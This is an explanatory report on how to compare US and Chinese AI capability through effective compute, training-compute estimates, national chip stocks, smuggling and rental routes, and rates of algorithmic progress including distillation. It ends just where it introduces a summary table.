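# Comparing AI capability across countries: effective compute, and telling algorithmic progress from distillation

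## What effective compute and distillation mean

Effective compute measures how capable an AI model is by the amount of computing needed to train an equally capable model with a fixed reference method, usually an older one. Researchers use it to combine how much computing a developer has and how well the developer uses it into a single measure. It has become useful for comparing countries because Chinese AI companies train with far less computing than their American rivals, yet release models that are only months behind. Greater efficiency probably makes up for part of the gap in computing, but people disagree about where that efficiency comes from. Chinese developers may have invented better methods, learned methods that others invented, or trained their models on the output of American ones, which is what most people now mean by "distillation".

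### Training compute

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on worked examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

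Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pre-training, a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those N is the number used per token. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

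Outsiders can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives both kinds of estimate for Meta's Llama 2-70B in its model database. Multiplying the 1,720,320 chip-hours Meta reported by the chip's top speed and an assumed 40% utilisation gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, while the formula gives 8.4 × 10²³. The two estimates are close, but Llama 2 is one of the best-documented models, and the database has a compute figure for only 38% of its 3,731 entries. These figures cover pre-training and fine-tuning but not the experiments that precede a training run, which account for most of the compute AI companies use, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

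More compute buys better performance in a fairly regular way, and researchers call the regularity a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from the version fitted for Chinchilla:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. L₀ is the part of the loss that training cannot remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but more and more slowly, so each further improvement of the same size requires a larger multiple of compute. People in the field therefore compare compute in ratios and powers of ten.

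Developers can also use this law to decide how to split a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. Before Chinchilla, they built very large models and trained them on too little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter, while the rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work is about 20. The DeepMind team predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on four times the data, would have been a better use of the same budget. They trained that model, and it outperformed Gopher.

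### Effective compute

Chinchilla and Gopher used the same compute, so the difference between them comes from the method. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of training compute, relative to a reference method. Ho and colleagues calculated that the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. Such a factor is called a compute-equivalent gain, because a developer who kept the old rule would have needed that many times the compute to do as well.

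Effective compute multiplies the two quantities:

E = C × A

Effective compute is training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A, where A = 1 for the reference method. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gave an early definition. It defined effective compute in 2018 as the compute needed to reach that year's capabilities by scaling up the models of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Over those years, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and methods for one image-recognition task became 25 times more efficient, so Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They called this the most speculative part of their paper. No one in 2012 ran the scaled-up models, and the performance of the scaled-up reference method is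 always extrapolated in such comparisons.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* plots capability on the vertical axis against training compute on the horizontal axis. Each method is a rising line, and a better method is the same line shifted to the left. A is the size of that shift. This assumes the lines are parallel. If the better method's line is also steeper, A grows with the size of the training run, and a value measured on small models will be wrong for large ones.

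The word "algorithmic" is also too narrow, because cleaner or better-chosen training text raises efficiency just as a new model design does. Epoch AI suspects that data account for most of the gains. Ho and colleagues handle this by splitting efficiency into effective parameters and effective data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. If a method makes each parameter worth two old ones and each token worth one and a half, then A = 3.

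Suppose the leading laboratory trains a model on 10²⁶ FLOP. Its method is the reference, so its effective compute is also 10²⁶ FLOP. The trailing laboratory has a tenth of the compute, 10²⁵ FLOP, but its method is three times as efficient. Its effective compute is therefore 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30% of the leader's. The leader could have trained an equally capable model with 30% of its compute. To match the leader, the trailing laboratory would need about 3.3 times its present compute, rather than the ten times it would need with the leader's method.

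### Three sources of efficiency that look alike

Nobody outside a laboratory observes A, so in real comparisons analysts infer it from estimates of effective compute and training compute. For example, they might test two models and estimate from the results that one has 0.3 of the other's effective compute, then estimate from chips and documents that it had 0.1 of the training compute. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives a relative efficiency of three. Any error in either estimate therefore affects the efficiency figure. If the trailing laboratory used chips that the analysts missed, and really trained on 0.2 of its rival's compute, its relative efficiency was only 1.5.

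Even a correct three would leave open how the laboratory came by it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three routes for a developer with little compute:

- It can invent. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, devised its own variant of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another.
- It can copy methods that others invented. Economists call this a spillover. Methods travel through published papers and open models, with researchers who change jobs or talk to friends, and through reconstruction from scraps of public information. An academic team built RoseTTAFold, a protein-structure program that came fairly close to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, before DeepMind had published the details of its system.
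- It can distil, using a rival's finished model to help train its own.

All three raise capability without the developer using more compute of its own, and a reader can't tell from a benchmark score which of them was responsible. One also can't simply assign each a factor and multiply the factors together. Hernandez and Brown warned that efficiency gains may combine in non-linear ways that are hard to predict.

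Copying methods that the leader still uses can at most bring the trailing side level with the leader, so copying alone should not push relative efficiency above one. A relative efficiency of three would have to come from inventions that the leader lacks, distillation, a leader that used its compute wastefully, or a miscount. It may also come from timing. If the trailing model is a year newer than the model it is compared with, its developer has had an extra year of new methods to copy.

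Forecasts depend on which of the three routes a developer uses. Epoch AI argues that only invention gives a compute-poor developer a real chance of overtaking, while the other two routes mainly help it keep up. Distillation also depends on the leader continuing to offer access to its best models. Forecasters therefore need to know how much of a trailing country's measured efficiency comes from each route, and what evidence could separate them.

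The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* distinguishes two rates of algorithmic progress. The catch-up rate is how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls. The frontier rate is how fast better algorithms improve the most advanced models at a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster, partly because existing strong models can produce training data for models trained with less compute.

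### Distillation, strict and loose

Distillation originally meant training one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2006 on compressing a large collection of models into one small model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

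Their argument was that a model's wrong answers carry information. An image classifier that sees a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot". An ordinary label only tells the student that the picture shows a BMW. The teacher's full set of probabilities, its "soft targets", also tells the student what a BMW resembles. Since these small probabilities hardly affect training as they stand, Hinton and colleagues enlarged them. A classifier computes a score z for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities:

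qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher value flattens the probabilities, giving unlikely answers more weight. The student trains on the flattened targets at the same temperature, then runs at T = 1 after training.

They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. In a second test, they removed every 3 from the images used for distillation, so the smaller network could learn about threes only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. It recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set after they corrected a single setting that had made it answer "3" too rarely.

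For a language model, strict distillation means matching the teacher's probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position in a text. That requires access to the teacher's internals, or at least to its full numerical output. Anyone can get this access with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters, or weights, for download, sometimes with limits on use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models. Customers normally receive only text, which shows the token chosen at each position but not the probabilities.

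People now also use "distillation" more loosely, to mean collecting a stronger model's written answers and training a student on them as ordinary text. Epoch AI calls this usage inaccurate, but it has become the common one. Many people also apply the word to training in which the stronger model grades the student's answers and the student learns to favour the kind that get high grades, which need not put any of the teacher's own prose in the training data. Developers can do both through a paid account, so any discussion of distillation from closed models has to include them. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of "distillation" from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). That accusation could be true even if Moonshot never saw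 Claude's weights or probabilities. Companies also routinely use distillation to train small, cheap models from their own large ones.

Distillation is hard to fit into E = C × A because someone else used part of the compute behind the result. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* identifies three pools of compute behind a distilled model: the student's training, the teacher's training, and the running of the teacher to produce its outputs. Analysts usually count only the student's training. The early language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, which looks like an efficiency gain of about thirtyfold. Including the teacher's training brings the total to 103% of BERT's training compute. The 3% figure is correct for a follower once the teacher exists, and the 103% figure is correct for reaching the capability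 for the first time.

### Assigning a model to a country

Most comparisons of this kind are between the United States and China. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China 15, and France, in third place, three, according to The Star's *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024* (2025). In data running to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of capability since 2023 had come from the United States, and it tracks China's models as trailing behind.

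Epoch AI assigns a model to the country of the organisation that developed it. Google DeepMind's models therefore count as both American and British. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) uses the location of the researchers' institutions, so a model with authors in several countries can add to each country's total. The usual test for the companies that matter here is where they are headquartered, which is clear for nearly all of them.

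A company may train its model in another country, on chips it doesn't own. Moonshot has its headquarters in Beijing, but Kratsios alleged that it had trained its Kimi K3 model on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand. 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risks for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian computing power are rising") reports the allegation and the reply of China's foreign ministry, which credited the country's AI progress to self-reliance and international cooperation and objected to the politicising of technology. Data-centre staff quoted in the article say that Chinese AI companies commonly compromise by training models abroad, where the best chips are available, and running the finished models at home. The Chinese companies rent time on chips held by the foreign data centres. This was mostly legal when the article appeared in August 2026, because American export rules governed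 the movement of physical goods.

The US government has since moved to close that route. In November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia capacity outside China in case of new limits. Four days later, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies headquartered in China, above a threshold of computing power, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

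An estimate of efficiency also has to count the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are. If analysts credit Kimi K3 to China but count only the chips in China, they leave any training in Thailand out of C, which makes Moonshot's methods look more efficient than they are.

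## Counting each country's chips and training runs

### Estimating one run in two ways

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D works when a developer publishes its model's parameters and training tokens. The hardware method works when outsiders know which chips the developer used and for how long:

C ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second the chip can perform. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the developer achieves. It is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

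DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 to try both. According to the V3 technical report, the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The technical report also gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training on Nvidia's H800. This is an H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with American export rules, with slower links to other chips but the same arithmetic speed. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. With the 40% utilisation that Epoch AI assumed for Llama 2, the hardware method gives:

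(2.664 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second figure is about 15% higher than the first, but the close match is partly luck. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. Using the 8-bit peak speed and the same 40% utilisation would give 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than double the first estimate. The formula implies that DeepSeek achieved about 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. The formula is the better guide here because DeepSeek published N and D, while an outsider has to guess utilisation. An analyst who has only chip-hours could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

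DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, on top of V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. It estimates that OpenAI's o1, the first model of this kind, took ten times as much, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but calls this a speculative guess. That estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute.

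Outsiders have even less information about many 2026 models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* ("Kimi K3's pre-training explained") reports that the model has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses 104.2 billion of them per token. Moonshot did not disclose the number of training tokens, the chips or the chip-hours. Based on the active parameters alone, each trillion tokens of pre-training would take 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. K3's pre-training took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it used as many tokens as V3's, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it used 40 trillion.

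The hardware gives a rough check. 腾讯科技 supposes that Moonshot had several thousand chips of the H100's generation. Five thousand of them, running for three months at 40% utilisation, would supply 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Somewhere around 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore plausible for K3's pre-training, or roughly three to eight times V3's. The check fails if Moonshot really used a large cluster in Thailand, as Kratsios alleged. In the same month, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model of similar size with 2.4 trillion total parameters, but that number alone is not enough for the formula. The leading American companies keep even their parameter counts secret, so we have no solid American figure to compare with K3's.

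### Experiments cost more than the final run

Experiments take most of an AI company's compute because a developer does the final run only once, after its researchers have tried many changes to the model's design, data and settings and discarded most of them. They must also repeat promising tests on larger models, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Epoch AI found that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with little compute, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. They evidently still have to do most of the testing themselves, even though they can copy other companies' methods.

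DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for V3 covers only the final training run, including the stages after pre-training. DeepSeek calculated it from 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes that the real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion. That can't be the cost of one run, but it is a plausible price for all the company's servers, which it also uses for experiments and for serving customers.

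### National totals

Epoch AI's newest estimate of each country's AI compute tracks chips through customs records. This works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ["The US alone holds over 70% of global AI compute and widens its lead over China"], 2026). Epoch AI then adds the chips that China makes itself. It finds that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was 78%. China has about 18% of the world's chips by number, but many of them are slower models.

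Analysts convert different chips to H100-equivalents so that they can add them up. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the usual method, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. By this measure, Huawei's Ascend 910C, one of the main Chinese chips, is about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.5. The conversion leaves out memory speed and the links between chips, which both affect how much of the peak speed a developer can use. Blablová and Rahman also note that utilisation in large clusters of Huawei chips has been poor, so a Chinese H100-equivalent may yield less training than an American one.

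Researchers have also compiled lists of known computing clusters. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put the United States at about three quarters of total performance and China at 15% in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The AI Futures Project estimated 75% and 15% for 2024, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave 77% and 12%. All these estimates give the United States five to seven times as much AI compute as China. They are not fully independent, since the AI Futures Project cites a survey of AI supercomputers to support its figure.

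Spending gives a rough check on the estimates of national chip stocks. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites public reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. A quarter of the money at 1.6 times the price buys about a sixth of the compute, which fits the stock estimates.

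### One of China's largest data centres

National totals don't show whether China has enough chips in one place for a very large training run. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It estimates how much heat the rooftop cooling units could remove from their number and size, and uses that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had the dense cooling that AI chips need, and together they had room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Moving fan blades, and what looked like vapour above a cooling tower, suggested that three of the four were running.

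They then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which chips would have been available to fill each building, allowing four months from sale to installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed this one. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will grow to only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

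Horinger is still large enough for a serious training run. At a poor 20% utilisation, 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's guess for o1's training compute, in about a month. That assumes a single developer has the whole campus and can make the chips work together. In the runs Huawei had disclosed by mid-2025, it trained models on only several thousand Ascend chips at a time, according to Blablová and Rahman.

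### Which gap to use

The size of the compute gap depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| National stock | United States and China, chips since 2022 | about 7× |
| Single data centre | Colossus 2 and Horinger | about 14× |
| Company spending | Anthropic and MiniMax plus Zhipu AI, 2025 | over 10× |
| Company's share of world compute | Google and DeepSeek, 2024 | about 15× |
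| Training compute of one model | o1 and R1 | about 10×, a guess |

The spending figure comes from Epoch AI, which finds an even wider gap for OpenAI. The figure compares Anthropic with two Chinese companies combined, so the gap with their average is over twentyfold. ByteDance and Alibaba are much larger than either of those two, and a comparison with them could look quite different.

A country with little compute can still train a strong model if it concentrates what it has. RAND compares chips to production lines: a manufacturer with few of them can still make one flagship product, but can't make many products or sell them widely. The AI Futures Project imagined China pooling 10% of the world's compute in a single national project while the leading American company held 15–20%. The gap between the two projects would be at most twofold, even though the national gap was fivefold.

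An effective-compute comparison should use the last row of the table. Effective compute is a property of a model, so C must be the compute used to train the models whose capabilities the analyst compares. Using the national ratio would give the wrong efficiency. Even comparing each country's largest training runs can mislead, because the largest run does not always produce the best model. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and ByteDance's Doubao Pro were inefficient for their size. National stock and company budgets matter more for forecasts, since they limit how many experiments a developer can run and how large its next model can be.

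### What the counts miss

Smuggled chips may be a large part of China's total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Leaving out that third would make the national gap look 1.5 times as large as it is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, published in April 2026, leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals and argues that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

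Some evidence of smuggling comes from comparing two countries' records of the same trade. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found a much larger mismatch with Taiwan, where China reports 75 times as much server value arriving as Taiwan reports sending. Part of this mismatch arises because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it goes first, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears in China's record of trade with Taiwan but not in Taiwan's record of trade with China. Many servers are also ordinary machines that export rules don't restrict. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average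 price of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they are AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put the value in the public records at about $11 billion or more for 2026.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Citing the South China Morning Post, Avdeev (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China bypasses US sanctions through the cloud"), estimates that they will rent about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that there were about 2 million in China at the end of 2025, so rented chips could add about 50% to that total. Customs records count rented chips in the country where they are located. Lists of owners do not show who uses them either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. The forecast for 2027 was made before the American rule of November 2026 on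 overseas data centres. That rule also added licence requirements for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The estimate 6 × N × D depends only on a model's parameters (N) and training tokens (D), so it doesn't change if the chips were smuggled or rented abroad. This is a strong reason to prefer the formula for Chinese models whenever the developer publishes both numbers.

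The formula 6 × N × D also leaves out the compute used to train any larger model that the model learned from. Meta, for example, trained some of its Llama 4 models on the outputs of a much larger model that was still being trained itself. If a company does the same with a model it never announces, outsiders can't know that there is more compute to count.

Reinforcement learning is the most serious omission for recent models. Ignoring it made no difference for V3, whose post-training used only about 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, but it does matter for K3. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* ("Beyond a million tokens, Kimi K3 learns to pause") (许, 2026) cites Moonshot's technical report as counting 51,219,741 sandboxes across training and evaluation. A sandbox is a temporary, isolated computer where the model can run programs and edit files while attempting a task. Moonshot has not published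 how many tokens the model wrote in them.

If K3 generated 50,000 tokens per sandbox and was trained on all of them, generation and training together would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a modest addition to pre-training. At 500,000 tokens per sandbox, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, perhaps more than all of pre-training. Long software tasks can easily use either number of tokens. An estimate of K3's training compute that covers only pre-training could therefore be too low by a factor of two or more.

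### Whether the gap will widen

The United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

China's own chips are unlikely to make up the difference soon. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these differences would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's output if it has no foreign memory. Even smuggling in ten times China's domestic supply would raise that only to about 11%. Some of Huawei's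 earlier chips used dies made in Taiwan by TSMC, which produced about 3 million of them for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of export rules. RAND puts their combined computing power at about a million H100s. Blablová and Rahman report that SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, gets working chips from less than half of its production, compared with 90% at TSMC.

The case for a narrower gap depends largely on access to foreign chips. If the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would supply more compute than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. China also has plentiful electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that its construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap. But electricity helps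 only if a country has chips to use it, and the AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough electricity through 2028. The project also thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls stays weak.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects the gap between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, under two US policies. If the US government lets Chinese firms rent chips from American cloud providers, the gap peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and falls to between threefold and fivefold by 2030. If it blocks remote access, smuggling and H200 exports, the gap doubles from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. The gap then reaches seventeenfold by 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly, or falls to fivefold if production grows quickly.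 Rhodium Group considers a muddled course between the two policies most likely.

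## How fast algorithms improve, estimated from past models

To judge a trailing country's efficiency, analysts need to know how fast the compute needed for a given capability normally falls. Matching last year's best American model on a tenth of its compute would be ordinary if that requirement fell tenfold every year, but remarkable if it fell slowly. Most estimates of the rate come from records of when past models appeared, how much compute went into them and how well they performed.

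### The scaling-law estimate

These records are hard to interpret because developers adopted better methods and larger computers at the same time. Ho and colleagues separated the two with an extended version of the Chinchilla scaling law, in which effective parameters and effective data grow at steady rates:

N_eff = N × exp(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × exp(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the growth rates to be estimated. Fitting the law to the data, with N_eff and D_eff in place of N and D, gives estimates of both rates. If a 2022 model predicts text better than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the difference raises the estimates of g_N and g_D. Because the two gains multiply, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every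 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. Only 231 had everything the equation needs: a date, a parameter count, the size of the training data and a comparable test result. Capability here meant the loss on three standard collections of text, two of them from Wikipedia. They compared about 90 variants of the equation by leaving models out of the fit and predicting their loss. In their preferred variant, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over a year, that is a factor of

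2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7

The interval runs from 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. After a recalculation with updated data, Epoch AI now gives a much wider interval for the same study, from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

Progress was probably uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models, was worth about 7.2 times as much compute, or nearly two years of average progress. They calculate that algorithmic gains from 2014 to 2023 compound to a factor of about 22,000, but no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The 2.7 covers both better data and better use of existing data, because the loss figures can't separate the two.

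The equation assumes that every developer has the same algorithmic efficiency at any one time, which is an especially serious problem when comparing countries, because the comparison is meant to capture differences between developers. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. If developers with little compute tend to have better methods, as may be true of some Chinese companies, the fit attributes too little improvement to compute and too much to the passage of time. The error is reversed if the biggest spenders also have the best methods.

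### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia text also misses much of what developers now work on. Post-training can make a model far better at mathematics or programming without making it any better at predicting an encyclopedia. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a single capability score that they derived from results on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed a simple relation between the score S and training compute C:

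S = k × ln(C) + q

The slope k is the capability gained per unit increase in ln C, and q is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The right-hand side equals k × ln(C × exp(q/k)), so exp(q/k) is the algorithmic efficiency A in E = C × A. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δq/k).

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods and data. Three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given q fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

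The estimate's weak point is k. Using only the first Llama family gives fivefold a year and Llama 2 gives fourfold, but Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives twentyfold. A low k raises the estimate in two ways. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the observed improvement, and each point of improvement is also equivalent to more compute. Including the statistical error within each family, the range is about 1 to 50 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

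The estimate also depends on which models are tracked. The sixfold figure comes from tracking the most capable models, which may lead because they used a lot of compute. When Ho, Denain and colleagues instead tracked the models with the highest q, those that did best for the compute they used, the estimate rose to ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

They also made a more direct check, which doesn't require k, by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute and measuring how fast the compute requirement fell. The results ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. They considered this method unreliable because there were so few models to compare, and left it in an appendix.

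### The argument for 60 times a year

Aaron Scher made the direct method the centre of his December 2025 post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, with some corrections, and capability from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index is an average of ten benchmarks. His procedure was:

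1. Choose a score, such as 30.
2. List the models that reach it, in order of release.
3. Keep each model that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Its slope is the catch-up rate at that score.

Scher repeated this at every fifth point on the index, using models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Eight of his twelve slopes lie between fivefold and thirtyfold a year, and the median is sixteenfold. His headline figure of 57, which he rounds to 60, is an average of the slopes on a logarithmic scale, with weights he chose by judgement.

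A single threshold accounts for much of the difference between 16 and 57. At a score of 45, the compute requirement appears to have fallen 30,000-fold a year. The trend line at that score starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less, but algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. Without that threshold, the weighted average falls to about 25. Scher's own best guess for the catch-up rate is twentyfold rather than 60, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

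In the comments, one critic objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, two models that performed poorly for the large amount of compute they used. Scher removed both and still got 44 for the weighted average and 16 for the median, and the critic conceded the point. The critic also pointed out that developers have increasingly tuned their models to do well on benchmarks, and that more benchmark questions have leaked into training data. Both make newer models look more efficient than they are, and Scher accepted them as important limitations. For the following year, Scher expected the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall twentyfold. The critic expected it to fall about thirteenfold, but warned that the index would overstate real progress.

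Missing models are another problem. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute, but Scher had no good compute estimate for it. With o1 in the data, the line at 45 would have started lower and fallen less steeply.

The procedure is also very sensitive to errors in the compute estimates, because it selects the models that seem to have used the least compute. A model whose compute is underestimated tenfold sets the trend, while a tenfold overestimate usually causes the model to be dropped at the third step. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an improvement of about 200-fold a year, largely because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

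Scher checked his result against two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about fortyfold a year. Because both models come from the same company, the comparison avoids the problem of one company using compute more wastefully than another. But Alibaba could have used the older model to produce training data for the newer one.

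### Why the estimates differ

The last column of the table converts each rate into the time it would take for the compute requirement to fall tenfold.

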